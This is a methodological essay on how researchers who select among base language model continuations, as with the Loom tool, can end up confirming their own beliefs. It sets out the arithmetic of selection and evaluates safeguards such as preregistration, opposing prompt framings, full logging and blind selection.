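# Safeguards against self-confirmation when researchers select language model continuations

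## How choosing among model continuations can confirm what the chooser already believes

A language model can continue one text in many ways, and some researchers use this to help them think. They write an opening, have the model generate a batch of possible next passages, keep the one they like best and repeat from there. After an hour they have several pages that they would not have written alone. Those pages often match what the researchers believed at the start, because they worded the opening with that belief in mind and then discarded the passages that went elsewhere. They may then mistake the match for independent support for their belief.

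The five proposed safeguards are to fix the prompts before generating anything, sample from prompts that lean in opposite directions, record every passage including the rejected ones, choose blind or let someone else choose, and give the finished idea to a colleague who saw none of the generation process. All five make sense in principle, but nobody appears to have tested directly how much they help people who work this way.

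### Base models, continuations and Loom

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, without the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. For any text, it gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe how a program generates prose by drawing one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adding it to the end of the text, and feeding the longer text back into the model for the next draw. Two runs from the same opening soon diverge. Each resulting passage is a continuation. The curator is the person who generates several continuations, keeps some and builds on them. The full record of the session is a tree, in which every continuation is a branch and new branches extend from the ones the curator kept.

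Continuations of the same text diverge more at some points than at others. Reynolds and McDonell note that at some points the model puts more than 99% of the probability on a single token, and forcing a fork there produces incoherent text. At other points it spreads the probability over many tokens, and forks lead to varied, coherent passages. So a curator has the most influence where the text so far leaves open what comes next, which is probably often the case in an essay on an unsettled question.

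The Loom interface made this practical. Its maker, a researcher known as janus, first used OpenAI's GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and found that a few more tries usually produced a much better continuation than the first. The game did not support branching, so janus saved alternatives in linked documents, then built a tool that showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. Janus finally built Loom, which *preface to simulacra and simulators* traces in part to the idea of a base model as a generator of branching futures. The main functions listed on socketteer's code page for *loom* are generating any number of continuations from a given point, viewing and rearranging the tree, and saving it all to a file. People still work this way. *First Cloth*, from June 2026, reproduces a small tree grown from a base version of GPT-4, with a human and two models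 taking part.

The 2023 post *Cyborgism*, by Nicholas Kees and janus, gave the approach its name and rationale. They wanted to speed up research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, without building autonomous AI agents to do that research. The human supplies the goals and judgement, and the model supplies variety. They prefer base models because, they argue, later training narrows what a model will produce. Low variance suits a company that needs every answer to be acceptable, but high variance is more useful to someone looking for one excellent passage among many.

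Later measurements support part of this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares how well assistant-style models and their base versions draw samples in stated proportions, across three model families. The assistant-style models strayed further from the target in every family, by an average of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The base models were not good at the task either, and all of them failed the targets with five options. A batch of base-model continuations is probably a fairer spread than a batch from an assistant, but it is not a reliable survey of the possible views.

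### The prompt and the choice

Janus's essay "Language Ex Machina" is a useful case because janus explained how it was written. Code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, wrote almost all of the words. Janus started with a prompt that was little more than a heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", then selected continuations on Loom and occasionally made small edits. The long, speculative essay is about language as something a machine can run. It contains invented quotations and links that lead nowhere, and janus told readers that not everything in it is literally true.

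Janus reported choosing every passage of the essay "with something like a destination in mind", aiming to steer toward certain concepts that janus had never encountered in writing but thought were coherent and therefore possible to find. Generating the essay and its unused branches also helped janus form and articulate ideas central to the "Simulators" posts, which present a base model as a system that simulates whatever processes could have produced a text. When a commenter remarked that a human had still judged which passages were good enough, janus agreed and replied that most of the ideas were janus's own, or too close to them to be a coincidence, even though janus had never told the model about them.

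The case shows that a curator can greatly influence a text while writing almost none of it. It doesn't count against the ideas in "Simulators", which readers can judge on their merits, and janus did not offer the essay as proof of them.

A researcher's belief can influence the continuations through the prompt, before anyone chooses among them. A prompt's framing is the wording that suggests which answer the writer expects, and it changes the probability of all the text that follows. Janus did very little prompting here, but the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code" already expresses a thesis. A base model that continues a document under that heading will mostly produce the sort of text people write under such headings, so few of the continuations will argue that natural language is nothing like code.

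Self-confirmation can also enter when the curator chooses among continuations. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes the core of the method as "manual iterative rejection sampling", which means generating some number of continuations, following one of them, and choosing again, usually within a paragraph. The number ranges from fewer than 5 on average to more than 100, depending on when janus finds one good enough. Janus's largest tree is about 10,000 pages and its longest branch about 300, so a person who reads only that branch sees about 3% of the material.

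Prompting and choosing are hard to separate in practice, because whatever the curator keeps becomes part of the next prompt. A base model processes sentences a person picked the same way as sentences a person wrote. Kees and janus point out that each generated token becomes evidence that affects later generation, so that, for example, a wrong answer makes further wrong answers more likely. The same should hold for a thesis. If the curator keeps a paragraph that mildly favours it, the next batch will probably favour it a little more, and the curator then chooses from that batch.

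The *Cyborgism* appendix describes how this feels to the person choosing. In one of janus's early stories, a character explained the fictional world in terms of a "Loom of Time". Janus steered the story toward questions about the Loom, and one branch produced an operating manual for a device very like the interface janus had wanted. Janus concluded that this could not have happened without sustained selection, and that one could steer the text anywhere without writing any of it. Yet janus had not chosen or foreseen that the revelation would come as a manual. Such surprises probably make self-confirmation hard to notice. Because many details of the passage are unexpected, it seems independent of the curator, even though the curator's choices made a surprise unlikely on the one point they were selecting for.

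Kees and janus list three ways their agenda could fail: it might not speed up alignment research, it might directly make AI systems more capable, or other people might use the tools to make them more capable. They don't list the risk that curators mislead themselves, although they concede that much of the evidence for the method is anecdotal.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a share *p* of the continuations a model would generate from some prompt supports a claim. If the draws are independent, a batch of *n* continuations contains no support at all with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one supporting continuation is therefore

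1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 20 this comes to 88%. The table gives other values, with batch sizes that roughly span the range janus reports.

| Share supporting the claim | Batch of 5 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A curator who rerolls, generating again from the same point because they disliked the last result, has no fixed *n*. If *p* is above zero, they will eventually find a supporting passage, after 1/*p* tries on average.

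A passage chosen from a batch because it supports the curator's claim is weak evidence for that claim. In a batch of 20, the curator will find at least one supporting passage 88% of the time if a tenth of the model's continuations support the claim, and more than 99.9% of the time if three tenths do. Reporting only that the model produced such a passage therefore does little to distinguish the two cases. The number of supporting passages would distinguish them better, since the curator should expect about two in the first case and six in the second, but a curator who keeps only the best passage loses that information.

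Some evidence suggests that those lost counts can be informative. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests whether the share of sampled answers that agree in meaning matches how often that answer is correct. For base models that answer questions directly, it nearly always does, even for models with under a billion parameters. Training a model to follow instructions can break the match, and so can having it reason step by step. These results give some support for keeping the whole batch, but the test questions had known answers and no one had worded them in the hope of a particular result. For a speculative research claim, the share of supporting continuations reflects the prompt and what people tend to write after such a prompt, so it would be a stretch to read it as the probability that the claim is true.

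The effect of selection compounds over repeated choices. A curator who picks one of 8 continuations at each of 10 steps reads only 80 passages but selects one of 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, possible paths. Suppose that 30% of continuations at each step lean toward the claim. An unselected path would lean that way at all ten steps about once in 170,000 tries. A curator who picks a leaning continuation whenever one is available has a 94% chance of finding one at any given step and a 55% chance of finding one at all ten. The actual chance is likely higher, because the share of leaning continuations should rise as the kept text accumulates.

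A choice among eight continuations conveys at most 3 bits of information, so ten choices convey at most 30, roughly enough to spell out six random letters. Because the chooser supplies so little, steering the model does not feel like writing. The model fluently writes the rest, and the result can read as a sustained argument.

Whether a passage supports the claim, which was treated above as a plain fact, often depends on how it is read. A curator who hopes for support will see it in more passages, which has the same effect as a larger *p*. The comments under "Language Ex Machina" show how widely interpretations can differ. One commenter called the essay no more meaningful than a Rorschach blot, while another had taken from it concepts they now use when thinking about language.

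Generating many candidates and keeping the promising ones is a sensible way to look for ideas, and how someone found an idea does not settle whether it is true. Selection becomes a problem only when the same passage serves as both the idea and the reason to believe it. It therefore helps to separate exploratory sessions from confirmatory ones. In an exploratory session, researchers may change prompts and choices freely, but they treat the output only as a source of ideas. In a confirmatory session, they follow a plan written beforehand, and the output counts for or against a stated claim. Nearly everything janus describes is exploratory, and the arithmetic above is no objection to exploratory work.

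### The 2020 discussion and the five safeguards

People noticed the problem within weeks of GPT-3's release to the public through AI Dungeon. In *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a 2020 thread on the forum LessWrong, the opening post warned that people were having so much fun that they were forgetting how easy it is to fool oneself. Because the tool worked like autocomplete, it was natural to undo, retry or trim dull output, and because the output was random, anyone could keep retrying until a good reply appeared. People then shared only the interesting transcripts, and readers upvoted the best of those. The post said that keeping the entire distribution would be better science but less fun.

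The participants were worried about one belief, that GPT-3 was clever. A curator's belief about another subject can be harder to check, because one can at least test GPT-3's cleverness by giving it new problems and counting its errors. But the remedies they suggested also work well for other beliefs. skybrian proposed that the software save the responses the user had passed over and let people share a result along with all its settings. "Generate-and-test is a legitimate approach, if you do it consistently," skybrian wrote, and the unused responses would show how good the generator was by itself. Another participant complained that AI Dungeon could not save the whole tree of edits and rerolls, so even a full transcript gave readers only the impressive version. That participant had begun to note where rerolls occurred, describe the range of outputs around any striking claim, and include some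 runs in which GPT-3 failed, but doubted that a failure rate alone would undo a reader's impression.

Others focused on the prompts. One suggested rewording the same prompt several times, since openings that seem equivalent to a person may affect the model differently. Another imagined several independent investigators testing the reliability of a precise prompting method with stated conditions for ending a run.

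One person replied that bad prompting biased results far more than cherry-picking did. Selection might make a success rate of one in a hundred look like one in one, but a bad prompt could lower the rate from one in one to one in billions. The same person added that critics were even keener to share GPT-3's failures than admirers were to share its successes. This is a fair point, and it also applies to people who select continuations for their ideas. A sceptic who rerolls until the model argues against a claim has learned as little as an enthusiast who rerolls until it supports the claim. The effect of bad prompts is also a reason not to ban rewording altogether. Some rewording only makes the model work properly, so a rule has to allow it before the test begins.

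The thread contains early versions of three of the five safeguards. The first is to fix prompts and stopping conditions before generating any continuations, so that the curator can't keep adjusting the question until the answer fits what they already believe. The second is to sample from opposing framings during generation. The curator asks the same question in wordings that lean each way, to see how much the wording affects the answer. The third is to record the tree throughout the session, which preserves the selection rate, the share of generated continuations that the curator kept.

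Nobody in the thread proposed the other two, which deal with people more than with prompts. Blind selection means choosing among continuations without knowing which prompt, model or condition produced each. In third-party selection, someone who did not write the prompts and does not know the hoped-for result makes the choice. Last, an outside reader judges the finished idea. This colleague comes too late to undo the selection, but can judge the idea without having seen any of its generation.

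### Three grades of evidence

Since the safeguards have such different origins, the evidence for them varies a great deal in how closely it fits. It falls into three grades:

- Tests on curators of base models, in which people choose among continuations and build on them, some with the safeguard and some without. The outcome that matters is what they believe afterwards and whether the belief is warranted.
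- Tests on people who use language models in other ways, such as asking an assistant for advice or accepting its suggestions while writing. The source of text is similar, but there is usually no tree and far less choosing.
- Tests from other fields, such as the effect of writing down an analysis plan before a clinical trial. These can be large and careful. The question is always whether the mechanism carries over to someone picking paragraphs.

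As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the first grade for any of the five safeguards, though some studies come close.

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) provides the closest evidence on how selection affects a model's output. Participants were paid for telling poems by GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, apart from human ones. They could not reliably identify the model's poems when people had hand-picked them, but could when the poems were chosen at random. Human selection therefore changed what readers could detect, with the model held constant. The effect may be modest, since success in one condition and failure in the other could reflect only a small difference, and *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes the differences as small. That 2025 paper also reports an experiment with haiku in which AI poems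 made with human intervention got the highest ratings for beauty. Both experiments studied readers, and neither examined what the pickers came to believe.

The largest set of records of people choosing among model continuations is probably the dataset that Lee and colleagues built for *CoAuthor* (2022). Writers composed stories and essays in an editor that offered five suggestions at a time from an unadapted GPT-3, and the software logged whether they took one or dismissed the list. According to *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024), the dataset covers 1,445 writing tasks, 615 of them argumentative essays, with an average of 11.8 requests for suggestions per text and an acceptance rate of 72.3%. If that rate counts lists from which the writer took something, writers accepted roughly one suggestion in seven. They chose among continuations about a sentence at a time,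 but they wrote 72.6% of the text themselves, and the study compared no safeguards.

Interface research represents branching conversations well but doesn't examine what users believe. *Conversations in Space* (2026) studied people using a chat tool that laid out their conversation as a branching canvas during ordinary work. They used branches to explore what-if scenarios and felt more in control, and they went to the canvas mainly to revisit earlier states or get an overview. The researchers logged usage and asked about workload. Reynolds and McDonell, whose five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3, likewise report on creative freedom and the sense of owning the text. They also made an observation relevant to self-confirmation, that users become passive and rely almost entirely on the model's output when an interface makes generating easy and editing hard. The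 user's contribution is then nearly all selection, which an ordinary copy of the finished text doesn't record.

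## Fixing prompts and stopping rules before generating

Other sciences have a version of the first safeguard called preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry before they collect data. It has had mixed results there. It is also easier to get around with a language model than in, say, a drug trial, because the researcher can try the model in private before writing the plan.

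### Exploring first, testing afterwards

The exploratory session needs no plan. Afterwards, the researcher writes down the idea in a sentence or two, along with what would make them give it up. Often they no longer need the model, because an experiment, a literature search or a sceptical colleague can test most ideas directly. A confirmatory session is needed only when the researcher wants to use the model's output as a reason for believing the idea, for instance by telling people that the model keeps producing it.

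The confirmatory session starts a new tree. Its prompts include none of the exploratory text, because the curator kept that text for favoring the idea, and its results exclude the exploratory continuations. Between the two sessions, the researcher can run a short pilot to check that the prompts work, for example that the model writes prose instead of a web page menu and writes enough to reach a view. A preferred answer can bias this check, since a prompt may seem to work when it produces that answer. Piloting on a different question of the same form avoids most of this bias.

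A confirmatory session only measures what a model writes after a given text. For example, a researcher may come to think that small research groups cling to mistaken results out of personal loyalty. Sampling from a base model can't establish whether this is true, but it can show whether loyalty comes up often when nobody is steering the text. The researcher was assuming that it does when they took the exploratory text as support.

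### The written plan

Here is a short plan for that example.

| What to fix | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the model explains why small research groups are slow to drop a mistaken result, it gives loyalty as the main reason in at least 30% of continuations |
| Exact prompt | "Small research groups are often slow to give up a result that turns out to be wrong. The main reason is" (no space at the end) |
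| Model and version | One named base model, with its release date and the checksum of its file |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1 |
| Number and length | 60 continuations of 150 tokens, each generated from the prompt alone |
| Rule for keeping one | Keep it as support if the main reason it gives is loyalty, friendship or reluctance to criticise colleagues. Text that gives no reason counts as no support |
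| When to stop | After 60, whatever the count, with no rerolls |
| What the result means | 18 or more count for the claim, 6 or fewer count against it, and anything between leaves it open |

A space at the end of the prompt matters because it changes how the model splits the text into tokens, and so what it is likely to write next. The model version matters because a company can change the model it offers under the same name. The decoding settings control how the program draws each token from the model's probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a top-p below 1 excludes the unlikely ones. With both at 1, the program samples from the probabilities as they are.

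The choice of stopping rule can double a curator's chance of finding more support than opposition, even with the same model and prompt. Suppose that half of all continuations support a claim and half oppose it. A curator who generates exactly 20 and then counts will find support ahead 41% of the time. If the curator instead checks after each continuation and stops as soon as support is ahead, they will stop within 20 continuations 82% of the time.

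People are most tempted to leave out the last entry. In the sample plan, if the model's true share is 10%, a session will reach 18 or more only about once in 70,000 tries. If the true share is 30%, a session will produce 6 or fewer about once in 5,000. Keeping these errors rare requires a wide middle band, from 7 to 17, and a session will fall in it about 45% of the time if the true share is 30%. A researcher who finds that too often can generate more continuations, provided they decide to beforehand.

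The plan also needs a rule for unusable output, because without one researchers can dismiss whatever disagrees with their hypothesis as incoherent. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, provide a template in which researchers define an invalid output, state how they will handle one, and set the rate of invalid outputs at which they will discard the model. In their own experiments, Thomas et al. reran each invalid output once with identical settings before excluding it, and dropped a model if more than half of its outputs were invalid.

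### When the model is available before the plan

As Thomas and colleagues point out, preregistration protects a study because the data do not exist when the researcher commits to the plan. This condition fails with a language model, because a researcher can try several prompts, note which one gives the answer they want, and then register that prompt. Everything in the plan would be true, but readers could not know that the researcher had already tested prompts and chosen this one for its answer.

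If each wording has a 5% chance of giving a false result by luck, and the tries are independent, a researcher who tries 11 wordings has a 43% chance of getting at least one false result. Running the registered plan afterwards on a fresh sample removes the luck of the first draw, but not the bias from keeping a wording because it pushed this particular model toward the desired result. At temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token, the second run largely repeats the first, so it doesn't remove the luck either.

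A curator who has spent a week exploring with one model already knows which phrasings it responds to, and will write the plan with that knowledge even when acting in good faith.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. Social scientists often have a model label texts and then run statistics on the labels, for example to test whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared the results with those from human labels. When the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant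 one for 94.4% of hypotheses. When the human labels showed an effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

Those figures describe what a determined person could find by searching. Baumann and colleagues also estimated that a researcher who chose one reasonable configuration and stuck to it would go wrong about 31% of the time with the best models they tested, which included GPT-4o, and half the time with the smallest. Fixing the prompt in advance stops the researcher from searching for a false result, but the fixed prompt may still produce one. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering several configurations and reporting the results of all of them.

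In *Prompt-Hacking*, an opinion piece from the same year, Kosch and Feger (2025) named the practice after p-hacking, the habit of trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. They also coined "PARKing", short for Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes. They want researchers to register their prompts, record how they arrived at them and disclose every later change, but they doubt that this is enough. They argue that even correct use cannot guarantee a valid analysis because the models carry biases, and their advice for most data analysis is "just don't do it". They offer no new data, and Baumann and colleagues' 31% supports their pessimism better than anything in the piece.

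### Registering the plan for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose testing on a model that does not exist yet, so that nobody can have secretly tuned a prompt to it. The researcher works out the procedure on current models, registers it along with criteria for which future models are eligible, and then runs it on the first eligible model released.

To test whether this works, the researchers needed tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. For the first, they asked models whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before language models were in wide public use. The true share of AI reviews is presumably zero, and they counted a result as manipulated if a model labelled 3% or more as AI. For the second, they used 100 pairs of food diaries that users of a calorie-tracking app had kept on consecutive days, and asked which day was lower in calories.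 Nobody had intervened between the two days, so the second should be lower about half the time, and they set the threshold at 53%.

They ran both tasks on 20 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released between August 2025 and May 2026, using 11 configurations that a researcher might plausibly try. Six used different prompts: a plain prompt, a prompt asking the model to consider evidence for the desired answer, more detailed instructions, suggestive wording, worked examples, and a strongly framed prompt with rules for unclear cases. Two more kept the plain prompt and changed the decoding settings, and the last three presented ten items at a time.

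Whenever a configuration gave a false result on one model, Thomas and colleagues checked whether it did so again on the next released model that gave usable output.

| Task | False results | Blocked on the next model | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 6 (26.1%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 12 (27.3%) |

The samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the share blocked run from 54% to 88% for the reviews and from 58% to 84% for the diaries.

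Most of that analysis covered models that already existed. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had produced a false result on the latest model before it. Only one of them, the food diary task at high temperature, did so again on Grok 4.20.

They then considered a more strategic researcher, who registers either the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model or the one that has succeeded on the most models so far. This researcher would still have failed at least 60% of the time. Limiting the eligible models to a single company lowered the protection, but never below 50%, though some of those counts are very small. The method also did not appear to suppress real effects. When they resampled the diaries so that the second day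 really was lower more often, the difference appeared with the next model about as often as in a repeat run on the same model.

Waiting for a better model would not replace fixing prompts and stopping rules in advance. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result under at least one configuration, so a researcher free to try different configurations would have found a false result.

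Many of the false results in the diary task were probably luck. A model that answered by flipping a coin would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, and 44 of the task's 184 usable results (24%) crossed the threshold. A configuration that had just succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, so it was hardly more likely to do so than any other. Picking a winner therefore gained the researcher almost nothing, but this also means the diary task is little help in understanding prompts that do push a model toward an answer. The review task is a better guide. There, 12% of all usable results crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of those where the same configuration had just done so, which suggests that some of the push carried over from one model to the next.

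Ten of the 12 false results that got through in the diary task came from two configurations. The plain prompt with a low top-p gave a false result on seven models, and in five of those cases it gave another on the next model. That was probably luck, because top-p should hardly matter at temperature 0, and when the same prompt gave five false results with top-p at 1, none recurred on the next model. With the worked-examples prompt, five of eight false results recurred on the next model. Eight cases are too few to be sure, but they matter for curators because people use base models in a similar way, by giving them a pattern to continue.

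### What carries over to open-ended text

Thomas and colleagues say they did not test free-form generation. Their tasks had two possible answers, and a program could identify which one the model gave. A paragraph from a base model may support a claim, partly support it or support a similar claim, and someone has to decide which it does. Registration can't settle that decision unless the rule for keeping a continuation is very explicit. All 20 models they tested were general-purpose assistants, while curators mostly use base models.

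A more basic reason to expect weaker protection is that much of the slant in a curator's prompt would probably affect later models too. Waiting for the next model helps when a prompt exploits a quirk of the current one, but an opening that states a thesis should pull any base model trained on ordinary writing toward that thesis. The method therefore probably blocks less than 73% of manipulated results when the openings are leading prose, perhaps much less. Countering that slant requires the second safeguard, prompts that lean the other way.

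The wait itself may also be longer. With four companies' assistants eligible, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next release and a mean of 14.5. New base models appear less often, because many companies release only the assistant version. A curator has a few ways around this, none of which anyone appears to have tested:

- Accept any new base model above a certain size from any developer. The next one may be poor, so the plan should include a quality check, such as whether it can continue three specified passages coherently. Thomas and colleagues suggest conditions of this sort, precise enough that an outsider could decide whether a given release qualifies.
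- Use an existing base model that the curator has never tried, which a colleague picks from a list after the plan is dated. This can't rule out a secret trial. It does stop an honest curator from relying on phrasings learned from a familiar model.
- Fix a rule for producing the prompt instead of the prompt itself. The plan might specify the first paragraph of the next article on the subject in a named journal. The model is then old, but the text it will continue does not exist yet.

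The last option seems the most promising for people who want to keep using a particular model they like. It also prevents the curator from choosing the wording, although the choice of journal can still introduce a slant.

### Preregistration in other sciences

Nobody has tested fixed plans on curators, so the best evidence that they make a difference comes from fields that have used them for years. The largest difference is for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

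Registration without that agreement looks much weaker. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. If researchers adjust their analyses to reach significance, or journals prefer significant findings, results should bunch just above the significance threshold. The bunching was no smaller for the 83 preregistered trials than for the others. However, economists can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, and only 44 of the 83 had a detailed analysis plan. Among results close to the 5% threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with such a plan than in registered trials without one. At the looser 10% threshold, the plans made no difference.

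Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) collected 459 psychology preregistrations and the resulting articles for *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*. A follow-up matched 193 studies from this set with 193 similar ones that had not been preregistered. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Brodeur and colleagues' evidence would suggest a benefit from preregistration here, because psychologists normally include an analysis plan when they preregister. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could be due to chance. The two groups differed clearly in planning. Of the preregistered studies, 55% had calculated the sample size they needed, against 23% of the others, and the median sample was 216 people in the preregistered studies against 116 in the others.

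All these comparisons share a weakness because researchers chose for themselves whether to preregister. Those who do may be more careful, and might report fewer false results even without a registry. Authors may also choose a registered report when they expect to find nothing, since the format guarantees publication. That would lower the share of positive results without making anyone more honest. Brodeur and colleagues found that the groups were uneven, with preregistration rates ranging from over 60% at some journals to under 5% at others, and lower rates among solo authors. When they compared trials that had a detailed plan with unregistered trials, the plan's advantage was no longer significant, and they suggest that self-selection may be part of the reason. Matching studies by topic and year, as the psychology follow-up did, can't correct for differences in temperament.

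Only random assignment would settle the question, and nobody will randomly assign scientists to years of preregistered work. A trial with curators would be far more practical, since a session takes an hour or two.

In a registered report, reviewers also criticise the plan before the study starts, and the authors know that a null result will not prevent publication. A curator working alone has neither advantage. So the 44% figure is probably a poor guide to what a private plan would achieve, and the economics results are a better one. They suggest that the benefit, if there is one, depends on how detailed the plan is.

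### Whether a fixed plan defeats the purpose

The plan applies only to the confirmatory session. Curators may object that a session without steering is no longer curation, and they are right. Curation works because a person notices something unexpected on the fourth branch and follows it, which no plan can anticipate. A researcher who never uses the model's agreement as evidence doesn't need a plan.

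The objection is harder to answer for ideas that appear only after a lot of steering. If a thought took ten pages of kept text to reach, 60 short continuations of a neutral opening will almost certainly miss it, whether or not it is any good. To handle this, the researcher can keep the many steps but remove their own judgement. At each step they generate eight continuations and pick one at random. After ten steps they check whether the final passage contains the idea, and they repeat the whole procedure perhaps 30 times. If the idea appears in none of the 30 final passages, the researcher was supplying most of it. The idea may still be right, but the researcher should defend it as their own and leave the model out of the argument.

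A fairer complaint is that confirmatory sessions are slow. Writing a precise plan, running it and judging 60 passages might take a day, and the result only shows what a model tends to write. For many ideas, looking for evidence about the world would be quicker. Researchers should probably run confirmatory sessions rarely and label everything else as exploratory.

### Signs that the plan is not working

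Vagueness is the easiest flaw in a plan to miss, because the researcher can follow a vague plan perfectly. Brodeur and colleagues contrast a registered outcome of "health outcomes" with one of "incidence of cardiac arrest". Vague registrations covered 74% of the results that their authors later published, and specific ones 68%, so the vague ones seemed to be followed slightly more closely. A rule such as "keep continuations that engage with the thesis" is similarly vague for a confirmatory session. To check a rule, the researcher can give it to someone else with ten pilot passages and see whether they both sort the passages the same way. If they don't, the rule is too vague, and the selection will depend on the curator's mood that day.

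Another problem is undisclosed deviation from the plan. Van den Akker and colleagues found that 52% of the preregistered studies they assessed had left out at least one registered hypothesis. Deviations in a curation session are typically smaller, such as a moved comma in the prompt or 72 continuations instead of the planned 60. Anyone with the plan and the log can find these in minutes. Deviating is often sensible. FORRT, a group that publishes training material on open and reproducible research, says in its guidance on replications that there is in principle nothing wrong with it, but asks researchers to list and discuss every change and explain how each affected the results. Many registries also accept dated amendments while keeping the earlier version. However, a curator who changes the prompt after seeing the first few continuations has gone back to exploring, and should say so and start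 again under a new plan.

The most damaging failure is an abandoned session that goes unreported. Suppose the first dozen continuations go badly, and the curator decides that the prompt was flawed and writes a second plan. If the curator reports only the session that ran to the end, planning has made things worse, because a reroll now looks like a test. Unreported studies are common even with public registries. Ensinck and Lakens, in *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, estimate that researchers had made public only 58% of the studies registered on the Open Science Framework, a large public registry, at least four years after registration. Researchers who had not shared their studies mostly gave practical reasons, such as lack of time or a change of job. Null results were the next most common reason.

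Someone could deliberately exploit the same gap by registering many plans in private and revealing only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat their method, and they rely on the registries to make it difficult. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public once an embargo ends. A dated file on the curator's computer has neither protection. Someone who keeps plans that way should at least number them and report every one, including those for sessions that stopped after a dozen continuations.

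## Sampling from opposing and neutral framings

Even when a researcher plans the question in advance, its wording may favor the answer they hope for. Sampling from several framings shows how much. The researcher writes one prompt that assumes the claim is true, one that assumes it is false, and one that assumes neither. They then draw the same number of continuations from each and read them all before judging any.

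The neutral prompt probably matters at least as much as the opposing one. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule from examples, and those whose examples had nothing to do with their own guess did best.

### Writing the prompts

The sample plan for a confirmatory session tested the claim that small research groups cling to mistaken results mainly out of loyalty. Below are three openings for this claim, each followed by the same unfinished sentence, "In the cases I know, the main reason was".

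| Framing | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Presupposes the claim | Loyalty, more than money already spent, keeps small research groups attached to results that turn out to be wrong. |
| Presupposes its denial | Money already spent, more than loyalty, keeps small research groups attached to results that turn out to be wrong. |
| Neutral | Small research groups often stay attached for a long time to results that turn out to be wrong. |

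A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the framing has to be part of an opening that an author might have written. The openings should match in length and quality, because a base model tends to continue clumsy or half-hearted prose in the same style. The loyalty and money openings above differ only in the order of the two reasons, and the neutral one is a word shorter.

A plain negation, such as "Loyalty does not keep small research groups attached", would work less well as an opposing opening. People who doubt that loyalty matters usually think that something else does, and the negated sentence gives the model little to write about except loyalty. But naming money as the rival explanation has a drawback, since loyalty and money may both be wrong. A researcher could write several opposing openings with different rivals, such as pride or fear for one's career, and divide the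 opposing draws among them.

Researchers should draw the same number of passages from each framing, because people tend to remember the best passage on each side. If two framings produce equally good passages but the researcher draws 40 from one and 5 from the other, the best of the 45 will come from the larger batch 89% of the time.

With 40 continuations of 150 tokens from each framing, the researcher has roughly 13,500 words to read, which takes about an hour. Shuffling the passages first helps, because someone who reads 40 supporting passages in a row will probably have formed a view by the end and may treat the rest as objections to answer. Hiding which framing produced each passage helps more. In a confirmatory session, the researcher also fixes all the prompts in advance.

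### What the counts can show

The researcher counts how many continuations in each batch give loyalty as the main reason. These invented counts, each out of 40, show three possible patterns.

| Loyalty opening | Money opening | Neutral opening | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 | 2 | Loyalty comes up almost only when the prompt supplies it |
| 34 | 3 | 15 | The opening largely decides the answer, and without a push loyalty is one common reason among several |
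| 35 | 22 | 27 | The model leans toward loyalty even after an opening that favours money |

A researcher who had used only the loyalty opening would have seen about 35 supporting passages in each of the three cases, and could not have told the cases apart. However, when the shares of supporting passages are near one half, two batches of 40 have to differ by about 22 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

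The 27 supporting continuations also aren't independent opinions, because they all come from one model and one prompt. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models often struggle to produce diverse creative text.

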